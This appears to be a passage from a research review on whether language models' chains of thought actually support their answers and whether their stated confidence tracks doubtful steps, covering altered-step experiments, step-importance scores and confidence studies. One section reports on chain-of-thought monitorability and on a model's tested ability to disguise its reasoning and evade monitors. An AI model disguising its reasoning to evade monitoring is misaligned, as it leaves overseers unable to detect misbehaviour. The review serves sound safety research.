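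Jia and Mu (2026) ran the most thorough version of the altered-step test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. An alteration might change "she buys 3 more apples" to "she buys 7 more apples", or confidently assert that a wrong option is right.

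The model can continue in one of three ways. In *silent bypass*, it uses 3 apples without mentioning the 7. In *self-correction*, it points out that the problem gives 3, not 7. In *error propagation*, it uses the 7 and gets the wrong answer. The step is load-bearing in the last case, because altering it changed the answer.

Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on three question sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). They repeated the test on two other small models. The table gives the share of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

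| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma followed the altered step more often on questions it found harder, probably because it could solve the easy ones without the written steps. Errors also spread more often from early steps (33.5%) than from late ones (22.5%), partly because more steps follow an early error and can go wrong.

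### Separating difficulty from the kind of alteration

In the Gemma comparison, Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations on GSM8K but verbal claims on the other two sets, so perhaps models are more likely to ignore numerical errors. To fix this flaw, they tried both kinds of alteration on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a task in BIG-Bench Hard.

| Kind of alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
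|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more on the harder task, whichever kind of alteration Jia and Mu used. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as more than doubling it. In their regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%.

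Some of the share that split assigns to difficulty may be due to the kind of alteration. On multistep arithmetic, numerical alterations did more than three times as much damage as verbal ones, and the regression included only numerical alterations for that task. Difficulty's share is still 97.1% when all of BIG-Bench Hard is treated as one level of difficulty, so the ranking probably stands. Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because the format and the alterations were the same for all of them. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, though the latter figure rests on only 54 continuations.

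*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in the model's hidden states and that the text gives only a partial view of it. Wang says that supporting the opposing view would require experiments in which changing the meaning of a step reliably changes the answer while the amount of computation stays fixed. Jia and Mu's results on hard arithmetic come close to that. Wang allows exceptions for tasks that really require explicit intermediate work, and long chains on hard problems may often be among them.

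### An unreliable judge and an uncertain contrast

A language model, Claude Haiku, sorted the cases that simple rules couldn't settle, but it was unreliable at telling silent bypass from self-correction. Among continuations that hadn't gone wrong, the share it classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% when Jia and Mu reworded its instructions in four ways. Two human annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. Of 119 cases originally labelled self-correction, they classed 86 as bypass. Any claim about how often these models openly corrected themselves is therefore shaky.

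The count of wrong answers didn't depend on the judge, but automatic scoring inflated it on BIG-Bench Hard. Human readers checked a random sample of 60 continuations across the three sets. They found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, where the original labels gave 44%. They also found it in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The three sets rank in the same order as under the original labels, but the gap between them is much smaller.

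Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning made the DeepSeek model better at checking itself, which would explain its low rates. I doubt that the experiment can show this, because they altered only the steps that came *after* the model's thinking block, in the write-up of a solution it had already worked out. With intact reasoning just above the altered line, the model may have had little need to check anything. (How well reasoning models recover from errors planted in the thinking itself is a separate matter.)

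### Ignoring a planted error can be good reasoning

Jia and Mu accept that silent bypass doesn't show that the original chain was unfaithful. If the problem says 3 apples and somebody has changed the working to 7, a good reasoner uses 3. Before Jia and Mu altered it, the chain may have been an exact account of how the model got its answer. Lanham and colleagues made a related point in 2023, that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful.

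But silent bypass does damage the record. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the altered text reads "5 + 7 = 12" and the model continues, "So she has 8 apples total." As with the dates of Einstein's life, the answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. A model that writes "the problem says 3, not 7" reaches the same answer and also corrects the record. The most important distinction for support tracking is therefore between bypass and correction, which the judge couldn't tell apart.

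It would also be a mistake to want a model's answer to depend on every written step. When a model follows a planted falsehood to a wrong answer, the text determines its conclusion, and it would be better if it didn't. Basu and Chakraborty found that models whose answers depended most on individual steps were also more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion.

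The accountant's defence applies only to tests that plant an error, so it doesn't cover Arcuschin and colleagues' paired questions or tests that cut a reasoning chain short.

### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each step a True-Thinking Score. They force the model to answer immediately after the step and record how much confidence it places in the answer it eventually gave. They do this with the step intact and with its numbers slightly changed, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average of the two differences:

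TTS = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are damaged. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, so the score, which is their average, is 0.16. The first effect is small because the model could reach the answer without the step. The second is larger because the step could still support the answer when the earlier steps were damaged.

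Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined it, which is good evidence that the score measures a real difference between steps.

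Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also cut chains short, asking for an answer after every sentence and looking for the biggest single jump in the model's confidence. In most chains one sentence stood out, and the answer no longer changed after it. They call this point the *commitment boundary*. The open model gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and Gemma-4-26B after 13 to 23%. The text after the boundary often contained hedges and rechecks, but these had almost no effect on the answer.

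To confirm this, they changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed the later text, where the model might have recovered. The later text also had some effect, since changing half the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. They excluded chains where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and including these would presumably have made the boundary even earlier on average.

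The two methods give different results for late steps. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that they hardly matter. Both could be right. A late sentence that restates the answer adds nothing if the model has already reached that answer. But if someone garbles all the earlier working, that sentence is the best remaining evidence of the answer, so it would get a high True-Thinking Score without having contributed to the original conclusion.

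Studies also disagree about difficulty. Jia and Mu found that difficulty was the main influence on whether steps matter, but Scalena and colleagues found that the model family had a stronger effect than difficulty did on where the boundary falls.

### Telling which steps mattered by reading them

Anyone who only reads a chain of thought has to guess which steps affected the answer. To measure how accurate such guesses can be, Du and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from just before each step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two passages began with almost the same text about a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second identified a wrong sign and raised the chance of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

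In the main test, which used chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed the odds by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that judged the steps by reading them did poorly, and the best scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

Training helped mainly on failed solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained models ranked as most important, 55 to 60% were actually important when the solution ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8 to 16% when it ended in a correct one. Du and colleagues suggest that failures may be easier because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model just states a wrong answer.

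A step can logically support a conclusion and still have no measured importance in this sense. Du and colleagues give the example of a step that works out one part of a logical expression. The conclusion depends on it, but a capable model would get that part right every time, so writing it down doesn't change the odds of reaching the conclusion, and its measured importance is zero. A map of what the conclusion rests on would have to include this step, even though a list of turning points would leave it out. The finding therefore means that readers can't tell from the text which parts of an argument influenced the model, but they may still be able to check whether the argument is valid.

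### Disagreement over which models reason decoratively

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time from the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The rate was 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.7% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode, 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the steps matter.

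The evidence for that explanation is weak. xAI hasn't said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classed it as not trained this way based on its behavior, which makes the argument partly circular. The two DeepSeek models had 32 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made its models of those sizes by training other models to imitate R1's outputs, without a further reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw chain of thought, so the removed sentences presumably came from the explanation shown to users.

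The results also conflict with those of Jia and Mu, who found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family silently bypassed 83.9% of alterations on GSM8K. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Jia and Mu altered a step and let the model continue writing, which gave it a chance to recover, whereas removing a sentence from a finished solution may not.

The results for Kimi-K2.5 depend heavily on the choice of test. It answered 96% of the mathematics problems correctly with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet removing any single sentence almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and say that the structure of the chain helps but its content doesn't. Redundancy is a simpler explanation. A single sentence from the chain was enough to recover the answer 90.9% of the time, which suggests that many sentences carried the same information.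 The chain as a whole could support the answer even though no one sentence was essential. Zhao and colleagues tested the later Kimi-K2.6 on harder problems and found that most steps had at least some effect.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains, and Basu and Chakraborty found that small models depended on individual steps more than most large general-purpose models did. Both results fit Jia and Mu's account, since the same question is easier for a larger model. But Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models. For now, a label such as "decorative" applies to a model only on the task and test used.

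### What the leading laboratories reported in late 2026

Laboratories mostly report *monitorability*, how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. It doesn't measure whether an argument supports its conclusion, but it would fall if models stopped relying on what they write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a substantial fall from earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw the full context.

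GPT-6 Astra is also much better at *controllability*, the ability to reshape or disguise its reasoning. Forkast gives it a score of 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model doesn't necessarily use this ability. OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

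Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what three laboratories had disclosed by mid-October. Anthropic reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for Claude Mythos Preview. In its audits for the Claude Sonnet 5.5 system card, it still found unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible. After adjusting for length, it found Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its chain of thought.

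None of the three laboratories reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman think a full set is necessary because each test catches a different fault. Adding hints exposes rationalisation, altering steps exposes text the model doesn't use, and rewording exposes information hidden in the phrasing. The laboratories also use different tasks and measures, so nobody can rank their models from these disclosures.

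The most relevant disclosure for support tracking is that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. According to press reports, it uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. An ordinary transformer has to pass long reasoning through the text, and a looped design would loosen that constraint. When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, the argument it writes may be sound, but a reader can't assume that the answer depended on it.

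## Whether stated confidence falls as doubtful steps accumulate

Readers judge poorly from a chain of thought which steps mattered to the model, but they can also ask the model for its confidence. A model that tracked the uncertainty of its steps would report less confidence in the whole chain after each uncertain step, and far less after a step that was probably wrong. Theron ran the most direct published test of whether models do this.

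### Two percentages after every step

Each model was prompted to solve problems in numbered steps and to write its step confidence and chain confidence after each step. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). Each attempted 400 or 550 problems from GSM8K and MATH eight times each, for 15,200 attempts in all.

Theron analysed only the problems that a model solved on 15 to 85% of its attempts, so that a failure to recover from a mistake wouldn't just mean that the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5 read each solution, with the percentages removed, alongside a correct one and picked out the first mistake. It found mistakes in 2,017 attempts. In a trial on 100 faulty solutions that people had already labelled, it had picked the right step 85 times, and it agreed with Theron's blind reading in 28 of 30 cases.

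| At the first mistake | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step confidence | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Average chain confidence | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average product of the step confidences so far | 85.9% | 95.5% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Share of mistakes where chain confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Chain confidence was almost identical to confidence in the latest step in every model, and mistakes barely affected it. Qwen's chain confidence averaged 95.1% at its first mistake and 95.5% across its flawless solutions. Chain confidence was also far too high. Only 36% of the Mistral attempts that Theron analysed were free of mistakes, but the problems were chosen from those Mistral often failed, so its overconfidence looks worse than it would on an ordinary test.

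### Why a small gap proves little

If a model rates its confidence in each step assuming the earlier steps are correct, its confidence in the whole chain should equal the product of the step confidences. Qwen's chain confidence was 9.2 points above that product, while the other three models' was within 2 points. The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that those three models combined the uncertainty from each step better.

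Three of the four models stated almost no doubt at each step, so it is hard to tell whether they combined their doubts. Three steps at 99.9% multiply to 99.7%, so a model that multiplies its step confidences would report nearly the same number as one that just repeats the last. At 95% per step, the difference is clear, because three steps multiply to about 86%. The comparison is therefore informative only for Qwen, which appears to repeat its last step's confidence.

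Even Qwen's numbers don't strictly contradict each other. The prompt asked about each step on its own, so chain confidence can be as high as the lowest step confidence if the steps tend to go wrong together. That could happen if the main risk was having misread the problem, which would affect every step. But errors in separate calculations usually don't coincide, so a chain confidence equal to the lowest step confidence is hard to defend for several steps of algebra.

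### Counting the steps works better than asking

Theron's near-chance AUROCs, between 0.50 and 0.56, come from comparing steps at the same position in their chains. Position matters because Theron counts every step from the first mistake onward as off track, so later steps are off track more often. Any score that falls as the chain grows therefore has a higher AUROC when all positions are pooled, even if it can't detect mistakes. The step number alone, used as a score, has an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, but the models' chain confidence reached only 0.50 to 0.60 in Theron's pooled comparison.

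Suppose a model could not tell which steps were wrong, so it gave each one 97% confidence and multiplied. Its confidence in the chain would be 97% after the first step, then 94%, 91% and so on. This would rank the steps by their position in the chain, so its AUROC would also be between 0.69 and 0.74. The four models therefore missed even the part of accumulated doubt that can be calculated from the number of steps alone.

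Theron also looked for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model expresses doubt at a mistake and then quickly dismisses it. Confidence didn't recover any faster after real mistakes than after false alarms. However, the models expressed doubt so rarely that this test included only 117 dips in confidence, 88 of them from Llama.

### What an inserted doubt does

In a further experiment, Theron cut solutions off just after the first mistake, replaced both percentages with 10% to introduce doubt, and let the model continue. For comparison, Theron set both percentages to 95% in some copies, and in others kept the model's own percentages but added a sentence saying that the step contained an error. The experiment used 80 faulty solutions for each of three models and 25 for Phi-4, with eight continuations of every version.

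Changing the inserted number from 95% to 10% raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 21.2% to 27.5% in Qwen, from 10.6% to 20.8% in Llama, from 4.7% to 8.4% in Mistral and from 2.0% to 24.5% in Phi-4. Most continuations still failed. The sentence pointing out the error worked better, with 13% to 43% reaching the right answer, but the models often failed to fix a mistake even when it was pointed out.

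A low confidence number also led models to abandon good work. When Theron inserted a 10% confidence tag after a sound step, Llama finished correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% after a 95% tag. Theron then added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever chain confidence was below 50%. With that instruction and the 10% tag, Llama showed signs of backtracking in 92.3% of continuations after a mistake and 91.7% after a sound step, so it followed the number without being able to tell whether the doubt was justified.

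### How accurate a monitor has to be

These results suggest a division of labour in which a separate monitor looks for mistakes and inserts a low number when it suspects one. Whether this helps depends on how often the monitor is right. Let *p* be the share of its flags that mark a real mistake, *G* the gain in accuracy when it flags a mistake, and *L* the loss when it flags a sound step. The average effect of a flag is

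*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is the break-even precision.

For Llama, *G* is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and *L* is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56%. At that precision, 56 of every 100 flags would be correct and would rescue about 5.7 solutions, while the 44 false ones would ruin about as many.

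| Model | Gain after a mistake | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision | With the instruction to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 44.6% | 20.5% |

The Phi-4 figures are uncertain because they come from so few problems. With the instruction to re-examine, Phi-4's loss after sound steps was not statistically significant.

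Llama's true break-even precision may also be higher than 56%. Theron measured the gain against an inserted confidence of 95%, but without a monitor Llama would have kept its own number. When it did, it recovered from 13.4% of mistakes. Against that baseline, the gain is only 7.4 points and the break-even precision is about 64%, assuming Llama would have done no better after sound steps with its own number than with the 95%.

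Llama's stated confidence would be a poor way to detect first mistakes. It fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first mistakes and at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. If one step in ten were a first mistake, only about 19% of these drops would occur at first mistakes, and more than nine in ten first mistakes would have no such drop.

A monitor that reads every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in five such steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Theron treats this as a 22.6-point loss of sound solutions, which overstates the loss because most solutions survive a false alarm. At 13 points per alarm, Llama would lose about 3 points over those five steps.

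### What Theron's test leaves open

The four models are small, none is a reasoning model, and all the problems were mathematical. The models also had to write percentages in the middle of a calculation, which is unusual. A model might have some internal sign of doubt that it fails to turn into a number, or it might be unable to recognise its mistakes at all. Theron didn't show the models their own unfinished solutions in a fresh conversation, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model could recognise an illogical step when they presented it separately, so some models may struggle to judge a step while still building on it.

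Errors in locating the first mistake probably don't explain the result. When Theron moved the assumed location of the mistake one step earlier or later, average chain confidence stayed just as high.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can express doubt without lowering its stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) elicited confidence scores from small models that handle images and text, just before and just after each point where the model hesitated, and the scores didn't consistently fall. In one example, the model hesitated six times, wrote a confidence of 9 out of 10 and gave the wrong answer.

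### Larger models on longer tasks

Nobody appears to have published results from Theron's test on a current frontier reasoning model. The nearest equivalent is *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models worked as agents on hard research questions, searching the web and reading pages, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

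Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. But the scores had become useful for predicting success, with average AUROC reaching 0.85 at the last step, compared with at most 0.60 at the halfway point. Larger models weren't always better at assessing themselves. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 had an AUROC of about 0.80 at the last step, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had one between 0.86 and 0.91.

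These models could lower their confidence when they didn't find evidence. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's first three searches produced no useful leads, and its confidence fell from 70% at the first search to 55% at the fourth. The fourth search produced a promising lead, and confidence rose to 85% when the agent opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer.

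The example also shows why early confidence predicted the outcome so badly. The agent doubted searches that it then abandoned, so those doubts had little bearing on whether it would succeed. Agents switched direction like this in 87% of attempts on one of the three question sets. In command-line coding tasks, where early actions have lasting effects and agents switch less often, confidence halfway through predicted the outcome better, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

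Theron compared stated confidence with the correctness of the steps so far, whereas Li and colleagues compared it with final success. Under Li and colleagues' measure, low confidence halfway through a failing search would count against the agent if a later search succeeded, even though it could be an accurate judgment of the first search. Their results therefore can't show whether larger models track the support for their intermediate conclusions. But they show that larger models' stated confidence isn't always near 100%, so Theron's results may not apply to those models.

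Agents are still overconfident after finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that a Gemini agent put its chance of success at 77% after completing its work, when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, instead of just assessing it, tended to give the best-calibrated estimates.

### Whether longer reasoning raises confidence

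A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to catch them, so its confidence in the final answer could reasonably rise or fall as the chain grows, though it should rise only as much as accuracy does.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that a model settles on a hypothesis early and then generates text consistent with it, so its confidence keeps rising after its accuracy has stopped improving. To test this, they gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of instruction, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They ran each version three times.

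The paper's figures don't support the idea well. Between the shortest and the longest reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence, calculated from the paper's other figures, rose from about 95% to 98%. Overconfidence therefore roughly halved, from 49 points to 25. The model was nearly certain even with the shortest reasoning, and longer reasoning mostly improved its accuracy.

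The paper's main argument instead relies on *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hiremath and Hiremath report values between 0.015 and 0.104. These values are arithmetically impossible, because the average can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was never below 0.245. Only 42% of the responses in the whole study had a usable answer and confidence score, and the researchers acknowledge that uncertain responses may have been more likely to be excluded.

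Newer models provide better evidence for the same worry. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude's confidence was less accurate after solving (expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). In other comparisons, though, confidence was often better after solving than before.

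Longer reasoning may not in itself change a model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between length and confidence. For most models tested, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the direction varied. The paper's explanation is that models respond to wording in the reasoning that expresses confidence or doubt. If so, a model that wrote its early guesses as plain facts could become more confident just by rereading them.

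*The Cost of Reasoning* reports that as an 8-billion-parameter model worked through visual mathematics problems, the probability of its eventual answer grew at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The model computed this probability rather than stating it, but the result shows the same failure to separate good chains from bad ones.

More reasoning can also make a model worse at judging how well other people's claims are supported. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict the confidence labels that experts had given to statements about climate science. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning limit between 64 and 192 tokens, and fell to 35.7% at 768. It returned to 41.7% at the maximum limit of 24,576 tokens.

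### Beliefs that move the way they already lean

If the investigator of the workshop fire is 70% sure that the cable was to blame but expects another hour's thought to raise this to 80%, the investigator should say 80% now. Further thought may move the figure up or down, but if 70% is the investigator's honest estimate, the expected change is zero. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

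He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that doesn't need to know the right answers. They took a model's belief at one point in its reasoning and its belief later on, and fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% gains, on average, 4 points more per step than one that starts at 40%.

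They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. They used three kinds of prompt. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for the opinions and 0.086 for the papers. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall.

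In forecasting, higher scores went with worse predictions. Combinations with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues didn't find a reliable link of this kind for the paper decisions. They attribute this to noise in those decisions.

The belief numbers are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning at each point, not figures the models stated, so the results depend on how GPT-4o read the reasoning. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the positive scores, because such errors make the slope negative. If GPT-4o accidentally rates an early belief too high, its next rating will usually be lower.

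A consistent bias in the ratings is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model is 90% sure throughout but opens with a cautious survey of the question, which the judge rates at 70%. When the model later states its conclusion plainly, the rating rises, and the score is positive even though the model's confidence hasn't changed. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether a model started too cautiously or ended too confidently, and only the second involves treating a guess as a fact. The poor forecasts suggest that at least some of the entrenchment was real overconfidence.

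Of the six models, only DeepSeek R1 had extensive training in reasoning at length. Without a special prompt, it scored lower than DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, in all three areas (0.050 against 0.116 on the opinions, for example). One pair of models is too little to show that reasoning training reduces entrenchment, and He and colleagues say they didn't study such training systematically.

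### Hedging and the quality of the grounds

Models usually express doubt in words rather than percentages. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning chain sounded, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 0.75 on olympiad mathematics, where it got 87% of the answers right, and 0.55 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it got 11% right. Its decisiveness fell much less than its accuracy. Individual steps can be right when the final answer is wrong, which would justify some of the remaining decisiveness.

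Gani and colleagues mainly compared the wording of a step with three estimates of the model's internal confidence in it. They found that reasoning models matched their wording to their confidence no better than comparable models without reasoning training. But the three estimates often disagreed about the same chain, so it isn't clear which one the wording should have matched.

A reader can learn something about Qwen3-32B's confidence from whether it hedges a sentence, but very little from which hedge it uses. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then ranked phrases such as "I think" by the average confidence behind them, and checked whether the ranking was the same from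 task to task. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings correlated at 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases, but at only 0.27 without it.

These comparisons all measure stated confidence, in words or numbers, against accuracy or internal confidence. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared hedging with the quality of an argument's grounds, which is closer to support. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. A judge model identified the type of argument each model used and asked the critical questions for that type. An argument about consequences, for example, might prompt a question about how likely they are. Two judge models then scored the replies on criteria that included whether the claims gave adequate reason for the conclusion.

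Replies with weak grounds contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "could" made up 1.34% of their text, compared with 0.88% in replies with better grounds. About 27% of the weakly grounded replies contained first-person doubt, compared with 19% of the others. They were about as long as the replies with the strongest grounds, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Models may hedge when they detect weak support for their case, which would be a form of support tracking. But the hedging may itself have lowered the scores for their grounds. Henselmans and colleagues say that their scoring records whether a model narrows its claim under questioning, but not whether the narrowing was justified. An honest caveat such as "this might not hold if the patient objects" could therefore make the grounds look weaker.

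Differences between models may also have produced part of the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for 68% of the failed replies, and Claude expressed first-person doubt about twice as often as the other models. A model that hedged and scored poorly in every reply would produce the same correlation without adjusting its language to the strength of each argument. Ruling this out would require comparing strong and weak arguments from the same model and having the judges score the grounds with the hedges removed.

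## What internal signals reveal about doubtful steps

A model that writes "99%" beside a wrong step may still have computed something that marks the step as doubtful. Researchers look for such information in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens and in its activations. They read the activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them, such as whether a step is true.

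### The spread of next-token probabilities

If a model gives a probability of 97% to "21" as the next token, it has little doubt about what to write. If it gives 50% to "21", 30% to "20" and 20% to "24", it has much more. *Entropy* measures this spread:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, the second case has an entropy of about 1.5 bits. The entropy would be zero if one token had a probability of 100%.

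Entropy is an imperfect measure of doubt about a claim. It can be high just because a model could write either "so" or "therefore", which doesn't affect the claim. After a model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, entropy may stay low for every later token, because each one follows from the line above. Token probabilities take the earlier text as given, so at best they resemble confidence in each step rather than in the whole chain.

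Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, studied how uncertainty changes over a whole chain. They used three measures: entropy, the quantity *p*(1 − *p*) for the chosen token (which is highest when *p* is 0.5), and how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the model's parameters, which they took as a sign of how well the training data informed the prediction. They calculated each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, producing six series per chain. They summarized each series by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how well a straight line fitted it. They trained a simple classifier on these 30 numbers, the *uncertainty trace profile*, to predict whether the final answer was right.

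| Model | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The profiles worked fairly well on school mathematics, but for two of the five models they were close to chance on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. All five models are very small by current standards.

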